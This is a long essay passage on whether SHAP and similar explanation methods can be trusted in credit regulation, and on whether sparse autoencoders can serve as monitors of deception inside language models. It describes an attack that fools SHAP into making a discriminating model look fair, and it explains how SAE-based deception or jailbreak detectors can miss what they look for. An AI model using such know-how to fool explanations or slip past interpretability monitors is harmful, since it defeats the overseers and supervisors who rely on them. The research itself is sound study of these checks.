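A reviewer with no right answer to consult could run a second explanation method and compare the results. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 American data scientists. Twenty-two said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. They counted different top variables, a different order or opposite signs as disagreement. Nearly all of them considered the raw numbers from different methods incomparable, so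 they did not count differences in those numbers.

Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. The simplest is the overlap between two methods' lists of the *k* most important variables:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

Suppose method A lists a missed payment, the card balance, a short credit history and recent applications, in that order, while method B lists the card balance, the missed payment, income and recent applications. The lists share three of four factors, so the overlap is 3/4. A stricter measure counts only factors in the same position and gives 1/4, because only recent applications match. The first measure matters more for a denial letter, because a letter based on method A would cite the applicant's credit history, while one based on method B would cite her income.

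The researchers compared six methods, including SHAP and LIME, on four data sets. For a neural network trained on records of American criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the variables in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data, which has 20 variables, while the defendant data has seven. It was severe on news text, but on images SHAP and LIME agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The results apply only partly to banks, because four of the six methods do not work on the tree-based models that many lenders use.

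When two methods disagree, someone has to choose between them, even though neither is necessarily wrong, since they may measure different things. When 25 people saw conflicting explanations side by side, they chose SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. Their reasons included its theory, their own intuition, and the belief that SHAP and LIME suit tabular data. The paper also reports that 86 per cent of practitioners settle disagreements arbitrarily or don't know how to settle them, but this figure comes from only 14 people. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no method and two tried to measure faithfulness.

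Agreement between explanation methods would not show that they are correct either, because two methods can agree and both be wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that these methods agree more often, and it treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks, which seems right.

### When the explainer and the reader want different things

Bordt and colleagues (2022) go further and argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for most of the situations in which the law requires them, because the party giving the explanation may have interests that conflict with those of the person receiving it. When a developer is looking for a bug, everyone on the team wants the most revealing explanation available. But a bank may expect a rejected applicant to challenge its decision, and then it has no incentive to help her find the decision's weak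 points.

This would matter less if an outsider could hold the bank to one correct explanation for each decision. But Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model's decisions have no single correct explanation, only a range of plausible ones that rest on different assumptions. The party that produces the explanation can therefore shape it, often in ways an outsider can't detect.

They also ask why explanations from people build trust. We deal with a doctor or a colleague repeatedly and can test their explanations against what happens later, and a person who explains badly faces consequences. But the loan applicant gets only one letter and can't test the explanation in it.

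An examiner with access to the model is in a better position, but Bordt and colleagues think she should ignore the explanations. She must be able to submit cases to the model even to check that the explanations relate to it. Once she can do that, she can test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates across groups on data she has chosen.

I find this last step the weakest. An examiner may be able to query the model, but the applicant can't, and the bank can't learn which reasons belong in her letter by comparing approval rates. Explanations can also save an examiner time by suggesting what to test first. Interests aren't always opposed either, since a bank loses money when it rejects good borrowers for spurious reasons, which gives its own validators cause to look for those reasons. The argument is strongest for readers who, like the applicant, will never get any evidence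 except the explanation.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society unwilling to give lenders this discretion should require inherently interpretable models. They add that they know of no research on how well those models work between parties with opposing interests.

### Symbols, rituals and theatre

Sociologists described similar patterns long before SHAP. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, which banned discrimination but didn't clearly define compliance. Employers set up equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which were visible signs of attention to the law whether or not they changed who got hired or promoted. Edelman later argued that courts came to accept such structures as evidence of compliance, and that employers had therefore helped define what the law required of them.

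SHAP's history has a similar loop, with supervisors in place of the courts. Firms adopted SHAP under an open-ended duty, and official papers then cited its popularity and offered it as an example. The parallel is incomplete, because guidance that lists SHAP as one option is a much weaker endorsement than a court accepting a method as proof.

Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) describes how auditors often can't observe the quality they are supposed to assure, so they examine the organisation's system of controls instead, and the organisation learns to produce records that suit an audit. Power called the results "rituals of verification". In a bank, the equivalent would be a reviewer who confirms that the SHAP procedure exists and that staff followed it. One could measure how common this is by sampling compliance files and counting how many record any test of the explanation itself.

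Critics of AI regulation use similar language. Chung and colleagues warn that governance could become a "box-ticking" exercise in which legal thresholds replace scientific standards. Guo, Wu and Yiu are the harshest, calling the status quo "regulatory compliance theater" in *Position: Current XAI Methods Cannot Satisfy Financial AI Explainability Requirements*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

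Their argument concerns financial systems built on large language models, a narrower target than the phrase suggests. Exact SHAP values are infeasible to compute for these systems if every token counts as an input, and LIME's rankings vary between runs on the same input. The models' own written reasoning is no substitute, since in one set of experiments only 1 of 426 biased outputs acknowledged the factor that had biased it. These are serious reasons not to extend SHAP to language models, but they apply much less to a credit model built from small decision trees.

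### What a weak duty still achieves

Defenders of explanation duties can reply that even box-ticking has effects. A lender that must give specific reasons can't use a model if it has no way to produce them. This is why Chung and colleagues, despite their worries about box-ticking, consider the American rule clear and workable within its narrow scope.

The duty also creates records. The IAIS recommends tracking data sources and model changes, logging significant activity, and making the reports available to supervisors and auditors. For some high-risk uses, it wants insurers to write down the causal relationships a model seems to imply, so that people can challenge them. A customer can dispute a written reason, and a later investigation can show that it was wrong. If a bank cites an applicant's income in a refusal letter but its model does not use income, the bank has a problem it would have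 avoided by giving no reason.

With explanations, reviewers may well catch gross errors, such as a model relying on something absurd. Some participants in Kaur and colleagues' survey asked what was going on with the 37- and 38-year-olds, or why marital status was the top predictor of income, and they tended to argue against deployment. Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022) similarly argue in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods* that, in discrimination law, the methods are useful in many cases but can't be the only safeguard of fair outcomes.

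I think the reply shows that explanation duties have some value, but not that their benefits outweigh their harms. A chart can also make people less careful, and the survey participants who saw scrambled charts were still willing to deploy the model. Much depends on whether reviewers investigate further after reading an explanation. If they do, even a flawed explanation may lead them to a real problem, but if they stop there, they may miss it. A supervisor could measure this by adding deliberately wrong explanations to a sample of files and counting how many the reviewers reject.

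### A warning in a footnote

For about three years, American lenders had official guidance that a post-hoc explanation was not enough by itself. The CFPB's *Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that a lender could not excuse a failure to give proper reasons by claiming its technology was too complicated to understand. Its first footnote covered methods such as SHAP, though not by name. It said that such explanations approximate models, that lenders "must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations", and that this might not be possible with less interpretable models.

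Taken seriously, the footnote would have ruled out checkbox explanations in American lending. A bank would have needed evidence that its SHAP values identified the factors its model had used, and without it would have had to reconsider the model. But the footnote did not specify what counted as validation, so a lender could have read it as requiring little more than a check that the numbers added up.

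The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the Bureau reasoned that guidance in general, even when lawful, should be withdrawn and should return only if it is needed to reduce compliance burdens. Nothing in that reasoning suggests that the Bureau had come to trust post-hoc explanations.

The withdrawal left the underlying rule in place, so a bank whose letter names the wrong factors still violates it, whatever method it used to identify them. But an applicant who receives a wrong reason can rarely tell.

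## What was learned about SHAP's validity, and how late

When Lundberg and Lee released SHAP in May 2017, the evidence that its numbers made sense to people came from 82 participants on a crowdsourcing site. Over the next eight years, researchers tested more practical inferences, such as whether a model's output rises when someone increases a variable with a positive SHAP value, and found that it often does not. Validation lag is the time between when people start relying on a tool and when tests show which inferences it supports. SHAP's lag lasted several years, even though one of the decisive counterexamples needs only a line of algebra.

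### What the first tests measured

Thirty of the participants considered a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. They had to divide the score of 2 between the two symptoms. The other 52 heard about three men whose winnings depended on the best quiz score among them. The first man got five questions right, the second four and the third none, so they won $5. SHAP gives them $3, $2 and $0. (The first man adds $5 if he comes before the second and $1 if he comes after, which averages $3.) In both cases, people's answers agreed with SHAP much better than with rival methods.

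So people seem to find SHAP's way of sharing credit natural. But compared with a patient who has neither symptom, SHAP gives the patient with both +1 for the fever and +1 for the cough, because each symptom adds 5 when it is counted first and subtracts 3 when it is counted second, for an average of +1. Curing her fever would raise her score from 2 to 5, though a doctor who saw the +1 might infer that it would lower it. The example that Lundberg and Lee used to support SHAP was therefore also a counterexample to one of its most tempting uses, predicting the effect of a change. Their test couldn't reveal this because participants only had to share out credit, not predict what would happen if a symptom went away.

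The fast version for tree models came soon afterwards, in the draft *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) and then in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018). Its running time grows with TLD², where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of leaves on any tree and D is the depth. For 1,000 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of 5, that is 800,000 steps, up to a constant factor, compared with about a billion subsets of 30 variables.

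Lundberg, Erion and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), comparing eight explanation methods on 21 metrics, using three data sets and three types of model. The tree version of SHAP did best overall, and it matched the consensus of human explanations in 12 simple scenarios. The algorithm is exact, so it has no random sampling error, which helps a bank that wants to give the same applicant the same reasons twice. However, the team designed the metrics itself, and human intuition was again one of the standards.

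Even the value function used by the fast version of SHAP was hard to determine. Sundararajan and Najmi found the algorithm's description unclear about what distribution it assumed for the input variables, and they got the answer from Lundberg by email.

### Counterexamples from 2019 and 2020

Sundararajan and Najmi posted their own paper in August 2019. They showed that the conditional version can give credit to variables the model ignores. They also examined what happens when that version takes its averages directly from the training data. Suppose no one else in the data has our loan applicant's exact income, card balance or any of her other values. Once one variable is known, she is the only matching case, so the average output is already her own prediction. The first variable in any order therefore gets the whole gap of 24 percentage points. Averaged over all orders, each of the four variables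 gets 6 points, whatever the model does with them. Treating similar cases as matches avoids this, but the shares then depend on how similar a case has to be to count.

In February 2020 Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, made a broader case against the method. Their simplest example is a model with one variable:

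$$f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$$

If x follows a standard normal distribution, the average output is 0. A person with x = 1 has an output of 2, and therefore a SHAP value of 2. Because 2 is the maximum output, any change in x would lower her score, though she may well think that a higher x would raise it.

They also considered models that multiply independent variables that each average zero. For an input of x1 = 10 and x2 = 0.1, the output is 1, and SHAP attributes exactly half of it to each variable, although x1 is a hundred times x2. The split is equal because the expected output stays at zero until every variable is known, so nothing in SHAP's calculation distinguishes the variables.

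With the conditional version, adding a duplicate variable can change the ranking of reasons even when no prediction changes. Suppose the card balance gets 12 points and a missed payment gets 10, and the two variables are independent and have separate effects. If the bank adds a second balance variable that always equals the first, the 12 points split into 6 and 6, and the missed payment becomes the top reason in the applicant's letter.

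Kumar and colleagues also questioned additivity, the requirement that a player's shares in two games add up to its share in the combined game. The Shapley value is unique only because of this rule, which a game theory textbook calls "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Additivity suits models that are sums of separate effects, but it is harder to justify as a requirement for explanations of other models.

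### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that failures like the one in Kumar's parabola are possible for a wide range of models. The paper appeared online in December 2022 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024.

Three models with one input illustrate the idea, using a baseline case of 0 and an applicant with x = 1. Model A returns x. Model B rises as 3x up to x = 0.5, then falls as 2 − x. Model C returns 1 − x up to x = 0.5 and x after that.

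| Model | Output at 0 (baseline) | Output at 1 (applicant) | SHAP value of x | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

When a model has only one input, that input's SHAP value is the output for the applicant minus the output for the baseline. The input x has a SHAP value of 1 in both A and B, but raising x to 1.1 raises A's output and lowers B's. C behaves exactly like A near the applicant, but x has a SHAP value of zero in C, so a zero doesn't show that the model is insensitive to the variable.

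The theorem concerns someone who sees a SHAP value and has to choose between two accounts of how the model behaves near the applicant, such as "the output rises with x" and "the output falls with x". It rests on these assumptions:

- The explanation method is complete, meaning that its values add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline average.
- The method is linear. If a model is a sum of one-variable functions, each variable gets the value it would get if its own function were the whole model.
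- The class of possible models is rich. It includes models that behave in either of the two ways near the applicant and follow straight-line segments elsewhere.
- Some of the baseline data lies outside the neighbourhood in question.

SHAP is complete and linear, and neural networks of reasonable size are rich enough. Let specificity be the probability that the person answers correctly on the rising model she handles worst, and sensitivity the same for falling models. Then for any rule she might use,

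$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rising" scores 1 + 0. No way of reading the SHAP value can guarantee a total above 1.

The proof extends the comparison of A and B. With one variable, completeness fixes the SHAP value at f(x) − E[f(X)]. The first term depends on the model at the applicant's own value, but the second depends on the model across all the baseline data, much of which may be far from the applicant. We can therefore choose any behaviour near the applicant, then raise or lower the model elsewhere until the SHAP value is any number we like. With several variables, we can build the model as a sum of one-variable functions, and linearity lets us do the same for each. So some rising model and some falling model have the same SHAP value. If the person answers "falling" with probability p when she sees that value,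 she is right with probability p on the falling model and 1 − p on the rising one. Her worst-case probabilities of being right on falling and rising models therefore add up to at most 1.

This result concerns what SHAP can guarantee, so it doesn't show that SHAP misleads people about any particular credit model. For a linear model, SHAP reveals the direction of a variable's effect if the reader knows whether the applicant is above or below average on that variable. The proof covers only interventional SHAP, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP.

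They looked for the problem in practice by training ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, including one of credit approvals. They found the right answers by shifting one variable at a time and recording the output. In almost every experiment, SHAP was close to random guessing, both for predicting which direction of change would raise the output and for detecting whether the model was especially sensitive to the variable. On the five tabular data sets, simpler methods such as LIME sometimes did much better, though they often failed too.

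None of these models was a boosted tree, the type most common in British finance. A tree model's predictions change in steps, so the formal theorem doesn't quite apply to it. The argument should still hold, because a tree model can also behave one way near an applicant and another way far from her. How often banks' models do this is an open question. A bank can rule out model B's behaviour by constraining the model so that predicted risk never falls as debt rises. The constraint then gives the direction of debt's effect, so a SHAP value isn't needed to find it.

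Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead running the model on changed inputs and observing how the output changes. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and we want to know whether changing a variable within a range of 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. By their formula, five random trials will detect such an effect 92 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. Testing ten variables together takes about 20,000 trials, which is still manageable for a credit model.

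### Credit for a variable that could not change the result

Two months later, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) raised a different objection. It showed that Shapley values can give more credit to a variable that is irrelevant to a prediction than to one that is relevant. The paper defines a variable as relevant if its value belongs to some minimal set of values that guarantees the prediction, and as irrelevant if it belongs to no such set.

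*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives a small decision tree for which SHAP can assign the largest value to a variable that doesn't affect the result. The tree has four variables that can be 0 or 1, and it returns 1 only if x1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. For the input (0,0,0,0), it returns 0. The zeros in x2, x3 and x4 guarantee that result whatever x1 is, and changing any one of them would reverse it. Yet x1 gets a SHAP value of +0.17, while each of the others gets −0.12.

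All 16 possible inputs are equally likely here, so the variables are independent and the interventional and conditional versions of SHAP give the same values. The problem therefore isn't caused by how SHAP fills in unknown values. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the proof to functions with any number of such variables.

Whether +0.17 is a mistake depends on what the explanation is meant to show. The tree returns 1 for 3 of the 16 possible inputs, and for 3 of the 8 where x1 is 0, so learning that x1 is 0 doubles the expected output. The score is therefore a sensible answer to how each fact moved the expectation, but a bad answer to which facts settled this case. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a thesis, had already described these as two equally valid ideas of the right explanation, one based on average importance and the other on minimal sufficient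 sets, and observed that influential papers wrote as if there were only one.

Marques-Silva and Huang go further and call the use of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed". They counted how often Shapley values rank an irrelevant variable above a relevant one in all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary variables. This happens in at least one of the 16 possible cases for 62 per cent of the functions, but in only about 10 per cent of cases overall. An irrelevant variable has the largest value of all in only about 0.16 per cent of cases. Most of these functions look nothing like a credit model, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a bank's letters go wrong.

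### When the findings reached supervisors

In September 2025 Pérez-Cruz and colleagues published a table of limits that supervisors should understand. It covers explanation techniques in general, including SHAP.

| Limit | What it means | Year of the research cited |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The explanation may not match how the model really decided | 2019 |
| Instability | A small change in the data can produce a very different explanation | 2018 |
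| Failure to generalise | The explanation may not hold for a wider population | 2020 |
| No ground truth | No accepted metric shows whether an explanation is correct or complete | 2022 |
| Misleading interpretations | A plausible explanation can be wrong | 2020 |

The table gives supervisors an accurate but general warning that explanations can mislead. It doesn't identify which inferences from a SHAP value fail, and it cites neither Kumar's counterexamples nor the impossibility theorems. The research it does cite was between three and seven years old, so some of the delay came after the problems had been discovered. In the same year, the international insurance supervisors suggested Shapley values as a possible condition for using complex models.

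The dates below are those of the first public version of each work.

| Date | Work | What it added | Time since May 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Lundberg and Lee | The method, with tests against intuition | – |
| June 2017 | *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* | A fast algorithm for tree models | 1 month |
| August 2019 | Sundararajan and Najmi | Conflicting versions of SHAP | 2 years 3 months |
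| February 2020 | Kumar and colleagues | Positive values that point the wrong way | 2 years 9 months |
| December 2022 | Bilodeau and colleagues | A general proof, with tests on real data | 5 years 7 months |
| February 2023 | Huang and Marques-Silva | Irrelevant variables that outrank relevant ones | 5 years 9 months |
| September 2025 | Pérez-Cruz and colleagues | A table of limits for supervisors | 8 years 4 months |

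Strictly, validation lag starts when people begin to rely on a tool, and that date is less clear. Bank of England staff published a default model that used this approach in 2019. If we count from then, the first serious criticisms came within about a year, the general proof after three to four years, and the table after about six. The early critics were not late by this measure. The slow steps were turning their examples into systematic tests and getting the results to supervisors.

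### Why it took so long

Mathematical difficulty does not explain why these results came late. Anyone familiar with parabolas could have found Kumar's example in 2017, and the core of Bilodeau's proof fits in a paragraph.

A better explanation is that SHAP came with its own uniqueness theorem, which Lundberg and Lee called a strong incentive for all methods of this kind to use SHAP values. The 2019 paper on trees described the results as "optimal" explanations, as defined by the properties in that theorem. None of those properties concerns what happens when an applicant pays off a card or a developer removes a variable, but a reader could easily take the theorem and the word "optimal" as proof that the numbers were useful. Completeness, the most reassuring of the properties, is one of the assumptions behind the impossibility theorem.

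Researchers also lacked ground truth for real models, so they compared explanations with people's intuitions or with the output of other methods. SHAP matched intuition well, and when it disagreed with LIME, either method could have been wrong. But ground truth is missing only for the vague question of how important a variable was. Anyone with access to the model can check whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score by changing the income and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues got their right answers this way, and they stress that researchers need to define the task before they can judge a method.

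Some task-based tests were run early on. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a model's predictions were correct. Such a result is easy to set aside if nobody has claimed in writing that the tool does that job. For example, a bank that files a SHAP chart under "explainability" has not made a claim specific enough for a researcher to refute.

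### Replies and favourable evidence

In 2020, SHAP's inventors and two colleagues answered the criticism about conflicting versions by distinguishing between "true to the model" and "true to the data". This answers the charge that SHAP is arbitrary, as long as people report which version they used. It doesn't help with the impossibility theorem, because the two versions are identical when there is only one variable, and models A and B still look the same.

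Kumar and colleagues describe a proposal by Frye and others to add causal knowledge by averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. In the earlier example where a missed payment and residence in a certain district always go together, the missed payment would get all the credit if we assumed that it came first causally. If we assumed that the district came first, it would get all the credit, even though the model never reads it. Kumar and colleagues regard this sensitivity to prior beliefs as a significant limitation. The limitation is at least visible, since someone who disagrees with the causal assumption can see what to dispute.

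Defenders could also say, rightly, that nobody should use SHAP to predict the effect of a change, but people have used it for similar purposes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study in *Nature* that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules for cancer trials had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. The theorem shows that such an inference isn't safe in general, though the study's conclusion may still be correct.

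The best evidence in SHAP's favour comes from studies in which researchers decided in advance which variables mattered. In a study published by the Bank of Spain, the economists Alonso-Robisco and Carbó generated artificial credit data and set the importance of each variable. They then trained models to predict default and compared SHAP with permutation importance, which shuffles one variable at a time and measures how much accuracy the model loses. SHAP was better at identifying the variables that mattered, though the results varied considerably with the data and the type of model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the study as an example of how to compare the reliability of the two methods.

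FinRegLab, an American research organisation, and Stanford researchers tested a range of commercial and open-source explanation tools on consumer credit models. They found that some tools could reliably identify variables that drove a model's decisions, but no tool was best at everything, and much depended on how people used the tools. These findings are encouraging for explanation tools as a group but support SHAP only indirectly.

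These studies don't contradict the theorem, because finding the main drivers of default is a different task from predicting what a small change will do to one applicant. Models B and C would cause no trouble in a test of only whether x mattered across many applicants. Studies that use artificial data are also limited because the researchers know what drives the outcome, but not what the model has learned. If a model misses a real driver, a faithful explanation will miss it too and score lower as a result.

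### Which claims SHAP supports

A non-zero interventional SHAP value, calculated exactly, proves that the model uses the variable. SHAP averages the changes in the model's output when the variable is added, and if the model ignored the variable, every change would be zero. This is the most secure inference available, and it is the one needed for an American denial letter. But a variable can matter a great deal and still have a value of zero, as in model C.

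SHAP is also reasonable evidence of which variables matter most across many cases. The tests on artificial credit data support this directly, though more strongly for some kinds of model than for others. The order of reasons in a single letter is weaker evidence, since it can change with the baseline or the value function. Much as a scorecard designer can defend measuring points against the average, a bank can defend its order as the result of a stated convention, but not as the only correct order.

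In general, an applicant can't tell from SHAP values what to change. *What's Wrong with Post-hoc XAI Methods for Loan Approval Systems?*, a post from a doctoral research network, gives the example of an entrepreneur who learns that 30 per cent of her rejection was due to her debt-to-income ratio. She still doesn't know whether paying off a loan would get her approved. The lender could find out by running the model with the lower ratio, which would work better than any further analysis of the 30 per cent.

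SHAP values also cannot show that a model is free of discrimination. Kumar and colleagues describe a 2020 attack by Slack and others that exploits the unrealistic inputs the interventional version creates when it fills in unknown values. The attackers built a model that discriminated when inputs looked realistic but behaved harmlessly when they looked artificial. SHAP's averages included many artificial inputs, so the explanations made the model look fair. A supervisor who compared the model's decisions on real applicants from each group would have seen the discrimination.

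## Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing as evidence

SHAP divides a prediction among input variables that already have names, such as income and missed payments. The quantities inside a language model have no names, so explaining the model from the inside first requires finding parts worth naming. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) treats splitting a network into parts, describing the parts and validating the descriptions as separate tasks. Sparse autoencoders split the network, and other language models usually write the descriptions. Validation has been the hardest task and matters most to an overseer.

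### From an activation to a labelled feature

A single number in an activation seldom has a clear meaning, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and using only a few directions at a time. An SAE tries to recover those directions. It turns an activation *h* into a list of strengths *z*, one for each learned direction, and then adds up the directions in those strengths to get a reconstruction:

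$$z = \sigma(W h + b), \qquad \hat h = c + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

The function σ sets negative strengths to zero, and some versions keep only the largest few. The directions *d_j* are the SAE features. Training adjusts them, along with *W*, *b* and *c*, to make the following loss small on average over a very large number of activations:

$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises large strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

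Suppose activations have only two numbers and an SAE has learned three directions: (1, 0) for politeness, (0, 1) for money and (0.6, 0.8) for deception. The activation (1.2, 1.6) equals both 2 times the deception direction and 1.2 times politeness plus 1.6 times money. Both versions reconstruct it perfectly, but with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.2 for the deception version and 0.28 for the other, so training favours the deception version.

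The training loss doesn't depend on what features mean, so researchers label them after training. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) followed a common procedure. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and allowed 80 to 320 features to be active per token, depending on the version. For each feature in a random sample of 200, a language model read up to 15 passages in which the feature was most active and wrote a short description. A second copy of the language model, given only the description, predicted which of 100 passages would activate the feature. Half of the passages did, so guessing scores 0.5.

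### What "no deception feature was active" assumes

An overseer might want to infer from the absence of an active deception feature that the model was not deceiving the user. This inference assumes that the SAE has a deception feature, that its label is right, and that it becomes active whenever the model deceives someone. An SAE that never learned the third direction in the example above would still reconstruct (1.2, 1.6) perfectly, but it would do so with the politeness and money features, and a reader would see no sign of deception.

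Something similar happens when researchers train an SAE twice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on Pythia 160M, a small research model. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had a counterpart in the other SAE pointing within about 46 degrees of it. Only 42 per cent of features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, the share was 30 per cent.

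Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. Across nine SAEs trained on the small model with different seeds, about 35 per cent of an average SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. For example, one SAE had a feature for articles and other common words in legal text, with a label score of 0.91, but its nearest match in a second SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Any single SAE therefore probably misses concepts that another training run would have found.

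Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features were more stable in a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. The figure is probably higher because they used a different model and smaller SAEs, with 16,384 features each. Both teams found that the exact matching rule made little difference.

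The features that failed to reappear also mattered less. Removing these unstable features did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many. Many unstable features responded to punctuation or fragments of words. As a group, they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but each SAE divided that region differently, as in the example of politeness and money.

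This is reassuring about most of what a model computes, but less so about deception. Unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44 per cent, so rarer features seem to be less reliable. A model's own deception is presumably rarer still in the ordinary text that researchers use to train SAEs.

Korznikov and colleagues tested how SAEs handle rare features using artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 present at a time and some far more common than others. All four types of SAE reconstructed the activations fairly well, explaining 71 per cent of the variance. But three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, and the best recovered 43 per cent. The SAEs found the common directions but missed nearly all the rare ones. Real activations have correlations that this test leaves out, so the percentages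 may not carry over. Still, the test shows that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a complete list of concepts, much as SHAP values can add up exactly and still divide the credit misleadingly.

### Labels that a random network can earn

A high label score does not necessarily show that a feature captures something the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of the same average and spread, trained SAEs on the resulting models, and scored the feature labels. In many settings, the scores for these untrained models were close to those for the trained ones, especially for the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters. Similarly, the SHAP explanations for the breast cancer classifier trained on random labels looked much like those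 for the classifier trained on real labels.

The features in the randomised models, however, tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while those in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A feature that responds to the word "lie" could therefore have an excellent score in a network with no concept of lying. An overseer would need to know whether a feature labelled "deception" also responds to deceptive text that doesn't contain words like "lie".

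Korznikov and colleagues ran a related test in 2026 by training SAEs whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points. These SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones on the standard measures.

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variance explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
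| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly fixed directions could still turn by up to 37 degrees during training, which leaves plenty of room to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. So training does achieve something, and they say they are criticising the measures, not SAEs in general. But a label score of 0.90 doesn't show much unless the developer also reports the score of a random baseline.

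### A contest with simpler classifiers

Researchers can avoid arguing about a model's true concepts by testing an SAE on a task with known answers. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues did this in 2025 for detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some requests included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The team trained its detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

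The team expected SAEs to do well on the new jailbreaks, since a detector built on a few meaningful concepts should ignore accidental patterns in the training data. It compared them with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the activation. The probe scored above 0.999 on the new jailbreaks, where 1 means that every harmful request ranks above every harmless one. Detectors that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Those that used about 20 features could, but they did noticeably worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

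This matters for the claim that no deception feature was active. The probe's success shows that the activations contained information about harmful intent. A reviewer who searched the SAE for a single feature that reliably tracked harmful intent would not have found one, and might have concluded that the model didn't represent harmful intent. Some of the information was also missing from the SAE's reconstruction, since probes trained on the reconstruction scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new jailbreaks.

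Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found much the same on 113 data sets, ranging from front-page headlines to logical entailment. They tested whether adding SAE-based classifiers to a choice of five ordinary methods would improve performance. For each data set, they chose the best method on validation data and then scored it on separate test data. Under normal conditions, this procedure picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 data sets, and average performance was slightly lower than with the five ordinary methods alone.

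They then tried conditions that ought to favour SAEs: scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test examples unlike the training data. SAEs gave no consistent benefit in any of them. In a later post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say that early results often favoured SAEs until they used a stronger method for comparison. That is a reason for caution about any reported success that hasn't been tested against a strong alternative. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that weak comparisons are still common. They cite a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often control a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods do.

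### Google DeepMind's change of course

Smith and colleagues responded by making SAE research a lower priority. In late 2025 their team described a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and would work on specific safety problems with whatever method worked, an approach it called pragmatic interpretability. The team now measures progress on "proxy tasks", which have objective results and stand in for a goal that matters. It regrets spending much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity.

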